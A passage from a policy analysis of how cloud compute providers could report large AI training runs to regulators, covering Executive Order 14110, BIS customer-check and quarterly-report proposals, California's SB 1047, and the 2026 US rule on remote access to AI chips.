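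With so few tasks left, the provider could ask customers about them directly. Heim and colleagues propose that large customers declare what they intend to do, and that the provider use classification to check these declarations and follow up on any mismatch. A false alarm would then usually lead to a phone call instead of a report to the government.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. Typically, a language model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference and can take up a large share of the computing. A run may therefore alternate between the patterns of training and inference, or show both at once on different chips. If the model is learning to use online tools, the run may also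 exchange data with the internet, which Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to do very little.

They warned that the outward signs of training would shift as methods changed, and that providers would have to keep updating their classifiers. The MIT jobs offer little evidence on this, since they come from an earlier generation of models and include no inference jobs for comparison.

Any form of training alters a model's weights, while ordinary inference leaves them unchanged, so changes to the weights should remain a sign of training whatever the method. Heim and colleagues list such changes in memory as a possible signal that would be difficult to hide, but providers can't currently observe them.

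A regulator could avoid the problem by basing the reporting duty on a customer's total use, whatever its purpose. It would then receive more reports from companies that only run finished models, but if the threshold were set at the scale of the largest clusters, there would probably be few enough of those companies to manage.

### What providers can't verify without code or data

A provider can't reliably tell from power readings or bills which data a customer used, how the model is designed, or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities and what the tests found. Executive Order 14110 called for developers to report several of these facts, including test results and the use of biological sequence data. Two training runs of the same size might look much the same to the provider even if one used genetic sequences and the other novels.

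Heim and colleagues reject letting providers read their customers' files. They put more hope in confidential computing, which runs a program inside a protected area of the processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. The hardware can produce evidence of what ran there, so a customer could prove to a provider or regulator that it ran a required safety test, for instance, or that it didn't train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary protected area. But in 2024 nobody had fully validated these uses in commercial operation, and one proposed method for verifying training data still required the customer to share sensitive data with whoever did the checking.

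For now, confidential computing mostly reduces what a provider can see. It helps the regulator only if the customer agrees to use it to prove something, so the law would have to give customers a reason to agree.

Compute accounting could let a customer show that it stayed below the threshold. Our example customer could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed. If it proved that 70 per cent of its chip-hours went to serving users, at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations would remain for anything else, which is below the threshold. An honest company could do this without showing anyone its model. A company that refused would be no worse off than before, but the provider would know to investigate it first.

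### Privacy and the US Constitution

Lu's article sets out the most detailed legal objections to monitoring by compute providers. It concerns US law, and much of it argues by analogy because courts have not yet decided cases about rules of this kind.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can normally look through material it holds, but it may count as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Lu compares compute monitoring with the law on images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned files for such images. The law required Google to report images it knew about, but not to search for them. By the same reasoning, requiring providers to report training runs they already know about should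 be constitutional, but requiring them to search customers' data for dangerous models might not be.

The kind of information the provider hands over also matters. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the numbers a person dials, because the caller passes them to the phone company, which records them for business purposes. Lu thinks records of computing purchased and used would probably be treated the same way, but that encrypted training data is different because a customer that encrypts its files has taken a deliberate step to keep them private. But the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which has never given a text constitutional protection.

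Chip-level monitoring falls between phone numbers and encrypted files. If a provider already measures utilisation to maintain its machines, *Smith v. Maryland*, which allowed police to record dialled phone numbers without a warrant, seems to apply. The argument is weaker for detailed measurements that a provider takes only because a law requires them. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. The same dispute could arise if a classifier flagged a training run and officials then examined the customer's data without a warrant.

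The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* test, the government may require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the burden is not excessive. Requirements to report chip-hours and customer names should pass this test. Lu is more doubtful about a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, which covered models that could aid malicious cyber activity. A provider would have had to judge what a customer's model might do, which is closer to an opinion than a fact.

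Lu objects most strongly to any law that would make providers write software to break their own encryption. The FBI demanded something similar from Apple in 2016 to get into a dead attacker's iPhone, but it found another way in before the courts settled the question. Lu argues that such a law would force companies to express a view of privacy that they reject, and would expose far more data than the government needs. The argument depends on treating encryption software as speech. Courts have treated some code as speech, but not purely functional code, and they haven't drawn a clear line between the two.

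This objection barely weakens the scheme that Heim and colleagues propose, since they don't want providers to read customers' data either. They answer privacy concerns by arguing that a regulator can learn what it most needs from billing-level information about a few corporate customers. Lu reaches a similar conclusion about which data the law can safely demand, but adds that a scheme becomes less useful as regulators receive less information.

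A compute provider's records can help enforce a rule based on the number of operations in a training run. A company's name, the chips it used and its hours of use are enough to show that it could have carried out a reportable run, and the regulator can then question the company directly. These records don't show what a model can do or what data went into it, so a government with rules about either will have to get that information from the developer and use the provider's records as a partial check.

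Reporting on foreign customers is harder, even when the provider reports only their bills. European judges have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because the agreements gave Europeans too little protection. Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if American providers must report on European customers to the US government. They suggest that a provider could report instead to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some of the information with the United States.

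## Reporting duties placed on clusters and cloud customers since 2023

The United States first tried to require compute providers to report on their customers in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order called for cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. For American developers, the government relied instead on the developers' own reports and on a list of large clusters.

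### Executive Order 14110

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) sets out three duties, with thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department chose its own.

| Who reports | What they report | Threshold | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of "dual-use foundation models" | Training plans, security measures, who holds the model's weights, results of safety tests | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Defense Production Act |
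| Anyone who acquires, builds or possesses a large cluster | Its existence, location and total computing power | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second | Defense Production Act |
| US cloud companies whose foreign customers train a large model | The customer's identity and the existence of the training run | 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster that meets the threshold above | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

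The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, which in this case was over malicious hacking. IEEPA's limit to foreign dealings probably explains why the order asked cloud companies only about foreign customers.

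The duty on cluster owners didn't make up for this, because an owner had to disclose its hardware but not who was using it. If Oracle had reported a cluster and OpenAI had reported a training run, the government would have known that the cluster existed but could not have checked OpenAI's figures against Oracle's bills.

The temporary test for foreign customers also had a gap, since a training run had to meet conditions on both total operations and cluster speed. A cluster of 40,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in under 90 days, but a cloud company would not have had to report that run because the cluster's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, was too low.

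For developers, the order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general one, although AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen below it. Cloud companies had no lower threshold for biology, so a foreign customer could have trained a biological model well above the developers' threshold without its provider having to report it.

### The survey of January 2024

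On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In a later proposal (Federal Register, 2024), BIS states that it collected information through this survey and refers to companies that had completed it. The proposal doesn't give the number of companies or their answers, which the Defense Production Act protects as confidential.

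BIS sent the survey to developers. Some of them own clusters, so BIS may also have learned about hardware, but the proposal mentions no separate survey of cluster owners. Cloud companies did not have to report on their customers, because Commerce had not yet written the regulation needed to require it.

### Customer checks for every cloud account

Commerce published a draft of that regulation three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the foreign-customer reports with the identity checks that a 2021 executive order had called for. That order targeted hackers, who may need only a cheap server for a few hours, so the identity checks applied however little computing a customer used, even in a free trial.

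Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from all new and existing customers, including Americans, to identify which were foreign. They would then have verified the identities of foreign customers and their owners. Each provider could have used any method that gave it a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have kept the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certified its programme to Commerce every year. Foreign resellers would have needed equivalent checks, and a US provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that failed to do them.

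The AI reports had a narrower scope. A provider would have had 15 days to notify Commerce once it knew that a foreign customer was training, or could be training, a large model with abilities useful for hacking. The report would have covered:

- the customer's identity and source of payment
- the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of chip
- the customer's security practices, and any breach in the past four years that had exposed model weights or code

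The draft defined "knowledge" to include deliberately avoiding the facts, so a provider that chose not to look at its largest accounts could still have faced civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA. The definition partly addresses the problem of gatekeepers who prefer not to know what their users are doing.

The draft also gave examples of who would have to report. An American company that trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building would have to report the run, and the building's owner would not. An American company that invested in a foreign developer partly through cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits on a covered model.

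BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher figure includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud computing. It judged that four large providers dominated the market. It estimated the annual cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million.

Handling reports on training runs and from foreign resellers made up only about 9 per cent of that cost at either end of the range, and most of the rest came from running and updating the identity checks. BIS also assumed that each firm would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. It allowed 20 minutes and $39 for each check, so a company that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million. The official range may therefore be far too low for the largest clouds, unless they could automate the checks.

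### What the cloud industry objected to

Much of the industry's criticism focused on the identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer rules costly and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services at scale, and wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. The objection is reasonable for hackers, who can open another cheap account under a false name, but much weaker for training runs that cost more than $100 million, because few customers can pay that much and providers already deal with them individually.

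The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) objected that identity checks on cloud customers threatened consumers' safety and online free speech. Limiting the checks to very large customers would remove most of this problem, since hardly any individuals rent thousands of AI chips.

Microsoft had earlier called for customer checks in advanced AI, but it asked Commerce to remove what it considered "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). BSA, a software industry group, thought customer checks could play an important role if they concentrated on the most capable models, and it wanted Commerce to separate the AI rules from the hacking rules. I think BSA was right to want the two separated, because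 combining them attached a report on a handful of customers to an identity check on millions.

CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several trade groups signed, raises a different objection to the AI reports. It points out that cloud companies don't readily have information about how their customers train or protect models. The companies would have had to ask the customer for most of what the report required, apart from the customer's name and chip-hours.

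i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) proposed letting providers rely on customers' own certifications about their models. A provider that only forwarded a certificate would add nothing to the developer's word. The certificate would be more useful if the provider had to compare it with its billing records, as Heim and colleagues suggest for customers' declarations.

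The trade groups also asked Commerce to consider limiting the AI reports to customers from "countries of concern", to avoid damaging relations with allies. The draft applied equally to British, Japanese and Chinese developers. The export rule of November 2026 took the narrower approach.

### Quarterly reports on models and clusters

In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing its one-off survey with regular reports. Every quarter, American companies and individuals would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any cluster they acquired or built above 10²⁰ operations per second, along with any they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety tests, which companies would have had 30 days to answer.

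Under the proposal, a company that had filed a report could not have stopped filing until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report. If a developer had stopped sooner, BIS would have noticed the missing form. The proposal included no comparable check on companies that had never filed.

The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so two linked sites could have counted as one cluster. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and excluded the higher speeds that chips can reach by skipping zeros. It still did not specify which numerical precision to use, although that choice can halve the number of chips needed to reach the threshold.

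Reporting can be cheap when a threshold covers only a few large firms. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. The whole industry would have spent $785,000 a year at the $157 an hour that BIS had allowed for lawyers in its January proposal.

The industry doubted that the burden would be so small. SIIA (2024), a software and information trade group, supported the order's aims but warned that quarterly reports would impose significant operational burdens. CCIA (2024) also supported efforts to make these models safe and reliable. Companies had some reason to doubt BIS's estimate, because BIS could ask about more than the topics it listed.

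Other commenters wanted BIS to go further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers to share information, and a chip registry to track large collections of hardware (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The last two would have given BIS evidence from outside a company's official reports, which BIS's proposal did not otherwise provide.

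The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, raised a more basic legal objection, arguing that parts of Executive Order 14110 stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose. It said earlier presidents had used the Act for supply-chain and production crises, whereas Biden was using it to regulate AI. BIS relied on the Act's express power to gather information for studies of the industrial base. It argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models and needed to know whether they were reliable. That argument is fairly strong for a survey but harder to make for a permanent system of safety reports.

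### California's SB 1047

California came closest to requiring cloud companies to check their American customers when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for, and then assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down the customer's training and any models the customer was running.

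These duties didn't depend on the customer's nationality. But the operator would have kept its records for seven years and given them to the state's attorney general only on request, so someone would first have had to suspect a problem. The federal draft required automatic reports, but only about foreigners. Neither text provided automatic reports about Americans, which a regulator would need to check American developers' reports.

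Falling computing prices could also have taken some training runs out of the bill's scope. The bill would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $164 million. If prices fell in line with Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year, the same run would cost about $74 million two years later, which is below the cost threshold.

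In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a serious objection to compute thresholds, but not to customer checks for models that exceed them.

### After the revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Neither Commerce proposal had become a final rule by then, and neither appears to have become one since. The revocation removed the order that the quarterly reports and the reports on foreign customers' training runs were meant to carry out.

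The identity checks rest on a different order, which Trump signed in 2021 on the last full day of his first term and did not revoke when he revoked Biden's. Commerce could therefore probably still finish that half of the January 2024 proposal. Providers would then have to identify their foreign cloud customers, but not report what those customers trained.

Executive Order 14409 followed in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes it as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models. The order prohibits licensing and preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It gives the government access to new models for a limited period before their release, shorter than the 90 days in an earlier outline. Officials may learn more about what a model can do from this access than from a cloud bill,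 but they depend on the developer to offer the model.

### Developer duties in the states, the EU and China

California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest developers must also publish their safety plans. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 but has no equivalent of that bill's customer checks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also places its safety and incident-reporting duties on large developers. A cloud company has duties under these laws only if it also develops frontier models.

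The EU's AI Act places many duties on "providers", but the provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, rather than the company that supplies the compute. A company whose general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate the total from the number of chips, their peak speed, how long they ran and their utilisation. A cloud company could confirm every figure except utilisation from its billing records, but the Act doesn't require it to.

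The EU's energy-efficiency rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as their energy and water use every year. Five hundred kilowatts is enough to power roughly 500 H100s, so the threshold is far lower than any the United States has proposed for clusters. The reports could help a regulator find large sites that nobody had declared, but they don't identify customers or training runs.

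China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer such services to the public. Those whose services could influence public opinion must carry out security assessments and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Chinese cloud companies commonly verify customers' identities under the country's real-name system, which would make it easier for the government to require reports on large users. The government doesn't appear to have published a national rule requiring compute providers to report training runs.

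### The Remote Access Security Act

The main proposal in Congress on cloud access, the Remote Access Security Act, also concerns foreigners. US export-control law was written for goods and technology that cross a border, but a foreign customer can use a rented chip without moving it. The act would extend the government's export-control powers to such access. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. The bill also needs the Senate's approval to become law.

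The Act would give BIS clear authority to require licences for remote access to controlled chips. It would not itself create a know-your-customer programme or a duty to report training runs, although BIS might need customer checks to enforce any licence requirement. It would not affect American customers training models in American data centres.

Bill Foster's planned bill for 2027, which would require a licence to operate advanced chips, could cover domestic operators. But such a licence wouldn't necessarily require them to report who rents the chips.

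### How far the domestic version has been tried

The federal government has hardly tried requiring reports on domestic AI training. It collected one confidential set of answers from developers in early 2024, under an order that lasted less than 15 months. None of the three federal texts would have required a cloud company to report an American customer's training run, and the state bill that came closest required cloud companies only to keep records.

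This history is therefore weak evidence about whether provider reporting works. The government got developers to answer questions in the 2024 survey, but the survey does not establish whether their answers were true, and BIS never had a set of providers' customer records to compare them with. A new president cancelled the system before the regular reports began, so it did not fail in operation.

American officials found it easier to justify monitoring foreign cloud customers than domestic ones, partly because they already had emergency powers over foreign dealings. The scheme rested on an executive order, so a president could end it with a signature. A statute would make a domestic duty on cloud companies more durable, but the statutes that California and New York passed do not cover cloud companies.

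## The 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for some exports of AI chips because of who would rent the chips after delivery. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS can't inspect every data centre, so it expects chip sellers to ask data centre operators about their customers, and operators to know the answers. The rule therefore relies on private intermediaries, though its purpose is to deny computing power to certain foreign companies, and it doesn't require anyone to report frontier training runs.

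BIS writes "super intelligence" where its older rules have "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2026.

### From buying chips to renting them

US controls at first depended mainly on where a chip was going. From October 2022, sellers typically needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary elsewhere. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed this by requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced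 Chips* (2023).

The 2023 rule did not state whether chips were "for" a Chinese company that only rented them. Afterward, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but appeared free to rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to require licences for advanced AI chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Buyers in 18 allied countries could have unlimited chips, embargoed countries could expect a refusal, and every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence (Mondaq, *Commerce Department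 Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's requirements. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule was still formally in the regulations in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). BIS didn't remove it until it issued the November rule.

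In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms was a red flag, because the models might be used for weapons programmes or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The warning did not require a licence for chip rentals in general.

Customer checks then became a condition of selling chips to China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed the agency to review exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips case by case. BIS had previously expected to refuse these exports. The recipient had to use know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the 2023 headquarters requirement still applied to Chinese-owned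 companies outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Some exporters may have assumed the requirement had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### When a supplier needs a licence

Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from the listed countries. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 of these, two more than National Law Review counts. BIS will consider each application on its merits. Applications to sell the same chips directly to a Chinese buyer usually face a presumption of refusal, so on paper BIS is more open to rentals than to sales.

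The threshold is low in hardware terms. National Law Review estimates that a customer would cross it with any of the following:

| Hardware | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chips | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 chips | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chips | 223 |
| GB200 racks, with 72 B200 chips each | 5 |

BIS's May 2025 guidance drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a 10-megawatt site has about 13 times as many chips as the new threshold.

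Data centres that are linked, physically or digitally, count as one, but unlinked sites seem to count separately. On that reading, two unlinked sites could each rent 600 H200s to the same Chinese company without a licence. BIS could close such gaps by telling individual companies that they need a licence for particular items and customers.

#### The duty to ask

Export law already counted being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, but BIS would often struggle to prove what a chip seller knew about the tenants of a data centre in another country. Note 3 to the new control therefore sets out what a seller must do to show that it lacked knowledge. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS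 treats that as a red flag, and the seller is presumed to "know" of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

The note removes much of the benefit a chip seller had from not knowing about its customer's customers. Sellers used to have little reason to ask about them. Now a seller has no good defence for not asking, and may not supply chips to a data centre that withholds the information.

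The seller still depends on what the data centre's operator tells it. The note, as National Law Review quotes it, calls for information about the data centre's checks but doesn't mention an independent audit of them. The operator could provide misleading records or fail to notice that a customer is a shell company.

### One shipment from seller to tenant

Suppose a data centre operator in Japan orders 2,000 H200s from an American server maker. One of its tenants is the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, and no other tenant comes from a listed country.

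Before shipping, the server maker asks for the operator's customer checks. The checks show that the subsidiary will rent 600 of the chips, or 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the shipment needs no licence. The subsidiary's Singapore address does not affect the calculation because its parent is Chinese.

The server maker must still send the operator a written notice and keep a record of it. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the notice states that BIS must authorise any later use above the threshold, that the operator is responsible for getting that authorisation, and that the operator must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

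A year later the subsidiary asks for 300 more chips, which would bring its total to 14.2 million TPP. No hardware moves, but BIS counts the change in use as an "in-country transfer", so the operator needs a licence before it can agree. The operator would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the American seller.

The operator can't avoid the requirement by supplying the extra chips from a linked site. The Chinese company also can't avoid it by having a Japanese start-up rent the chips and train a model on its behalf, if the operator knows about the arrangement. BIS counts access by a customer that trains models for a listed company, takes part in the training or provides models to that company.

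| Step | Who acts | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The seller collects the operator's customer checks | Nothing, unless it asks for the records |
| Delivery without a licence | The seller sends a notice and keeps a record of it | Nothing, unless it asks for the record |
| Tenant grows past the threshold | The operator applies for a licence | An application |
| Next order | The seller collects the checks again | An application, if the seller also needs a licence |

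BIS learns about the tenant only if someone applies, answers a request for records or informs on the others. Until then, the operator and the seller hold the information. If the operator doesn't apply, the seller may notice when the operator places its next order, provided the operator's records are truthful.

An operator that needs no more chips has less to lose by ignoring the rule. BIS can still put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to it, but this penalty also works mainly by withholding goods. The threat of losing supply should be strong while the industry is expanding so fast, because an operator that couldn't get more chips would soon fall behind.

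### Five countries and one exempt use

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. If the data centre in the example were in Malaysia, the server maker would need a licence whoever the tenants were. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. BIS names only the five countries in the rule's summary. Exports to most of the Middle East already needed licences under older controls, so the rule may mainly change the form of an existing requirement for the Emirates.

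American companies building in the five countries don't need this destination licence, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report identifies the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports resemble the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed, but they cover only American recipients in the five countries. BIS could detect missing chips by comparing the reports with what it finds at a site, but the reports won't show who rents the chips.

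The remote-access control has no such exemption for data centres that American companies run, as WilmerHale points out. An American hyperscaler in Malaysia can receive chips without the destination licence, but it needs BIS's permission to give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP.

The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception applies only if the customer uses the chips for nothing else, and it excludes systems that generate text, images, software or other new content.

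To use the exception, a company must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the company has done. BIS will therefore receive reports about some large Chinese customers whose access is allowed to continue, but it may receive none about one that rents 700 H100s to train a language model.

It could be hard to confirm that a customer uses thousands of chips only for recommendations, because recommender systems need training too. Verification will probably depend mostly on the customer's own declaration.

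Companies may not be able to count on the exception for long. Katten found that the preamble, in which BIS explains the rule, appears to contradict the rule itself. According to the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. BIS would have to correct one of the two passages, and Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

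### When and where the rule applies

The rule's new requirements took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, as the rule provides and Morrison Foerster confirms. Press reports gave conflicting start dates, and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* wrongly stated that the requirements would start in 90 days.

The 90 days apply only to data centres that were already providing more than the threshold amount to companies from the listed countries. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. Applying by then may not be enough, because the rule requires them to "obtain" the licence, and BIS controls how long that takes. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

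Law firms also disagree about whether public comments are due on 18 or 19 January 2027. The 19th appears to be right, because sixty days from publication falls on the 18th, a federal holiday.

#### Data centres inside the United States

According to an analysis in National Law Review, the control doesn't cover data centres in the United States, even though it applies to data centres "wherever located". A supplier needs a licence only to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country, and sending chips from a factory in Texas to a data centre in Virginia isn't exporting them. BIS also refers to "overseas" data centres in the rule's summary and to the "foreign data center" in the note on customer checks. The argument is strong, and none of the law firms' summaries contradicts it.

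A Chinese company could therefore rent 40,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence under this rule, although it would need one to rent 800 in Japan. Other restrictions might stop it, for instance if the company were on a sanctions list or the work had a military purpose. But the 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies report on large foreign customers never took effect, so BIS has no routine way to learn about the rental.

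American officials can serve a warrant on a data centre in Virginia and order a US company to cut off a customer. These powers give some justification for treating foreign sites more strictly, but they don't help if nobody knows there is anything to look for.

### BIS's authority over rented computing

BIS once advised that a company selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

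WilmerHale quotes this advice and questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the authority for all of the new rule. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to remote access but has not become law. If BIS has to defend the rule in court, a challenger will surely ask why it supported a bill to grant a power it now claims it already had.

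BIS's best answer is that it regulates the chips and their use, not the computing service itself. Export law has long allowed the government to require a licence because of what a buyer will do with a product, and a licence at the time of sale fits that tradition well. The argument is weaker for the Japanese operator in the example, who needs a licence a year after delivery because a tenant wants to rent 300 more chips. BIS calls this a transfer, but only a service contract has changed.

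The treatment of existing services is also unclear. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition a data centre would break by continuing without a licence after the 90 days. The only threatened consequence is "future export restrictions".

A court could strike down the duties on operators but leave those on sellers. Sellers would still have to ask about tenants with every new order, but BIS would lose its direct authority over operators between orders. That loss would matter most for operators that have finished buying chips.

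The rule's origins may also make it less stable. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing the rule. It is an interim rule, and BIS can revise it after public comment.

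### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. In the preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, BIS argues that the phrase "for an entity" was never limited to companies that received the chips themselves. BIS says it also covers, for example, a listed company that paid for the chips, directly or indirectly, or one that was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre's computing. BIS defines a primary user as one with more than 50 per cent of the total.

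This older test is based on a share of the data centre and the new one on an amount of computing power, so the same rental can easily fail one and pass the other.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | 50 per cent test | 12 million TPP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | Over | Under |
| 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | Over | Over |
| 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | Under | Over, by a factor of 53 |

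A rental below the new threshold can still be unlawful, as the 1,000-chip data centre shows, because the 50 per cent test as BIS describes it has no minimum size. BIS wanted a second test because a Chinese company could rent enough chips in the largest data centre for a frontier training run and still be a minority customer.

BIS's reading of the 2023 wording is possible, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity", but its own conduct is evidence against that reading. It had advised that computing services were outside its regulations, it had supported legislation to bring them in, and its May 2025 warning about cloud companies concerned only possible weapons and military-intelligence uses. National Law Review treats the claim as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A company that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2024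 had good reason to think it was acting legally. Penalising that rental would be much harder to defend than requiring a licence for a new one.

BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to come forward voluntarily. Their disclosures would give it detailed information about past rentals that it could hardly get otherwise. But a company that discloses a rental admits to a violation, and a court might later decide that the rental didn't break the rule. Katten recommends that companies speak to a lawyer before disclosing.

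### The burden on suppliers and operators

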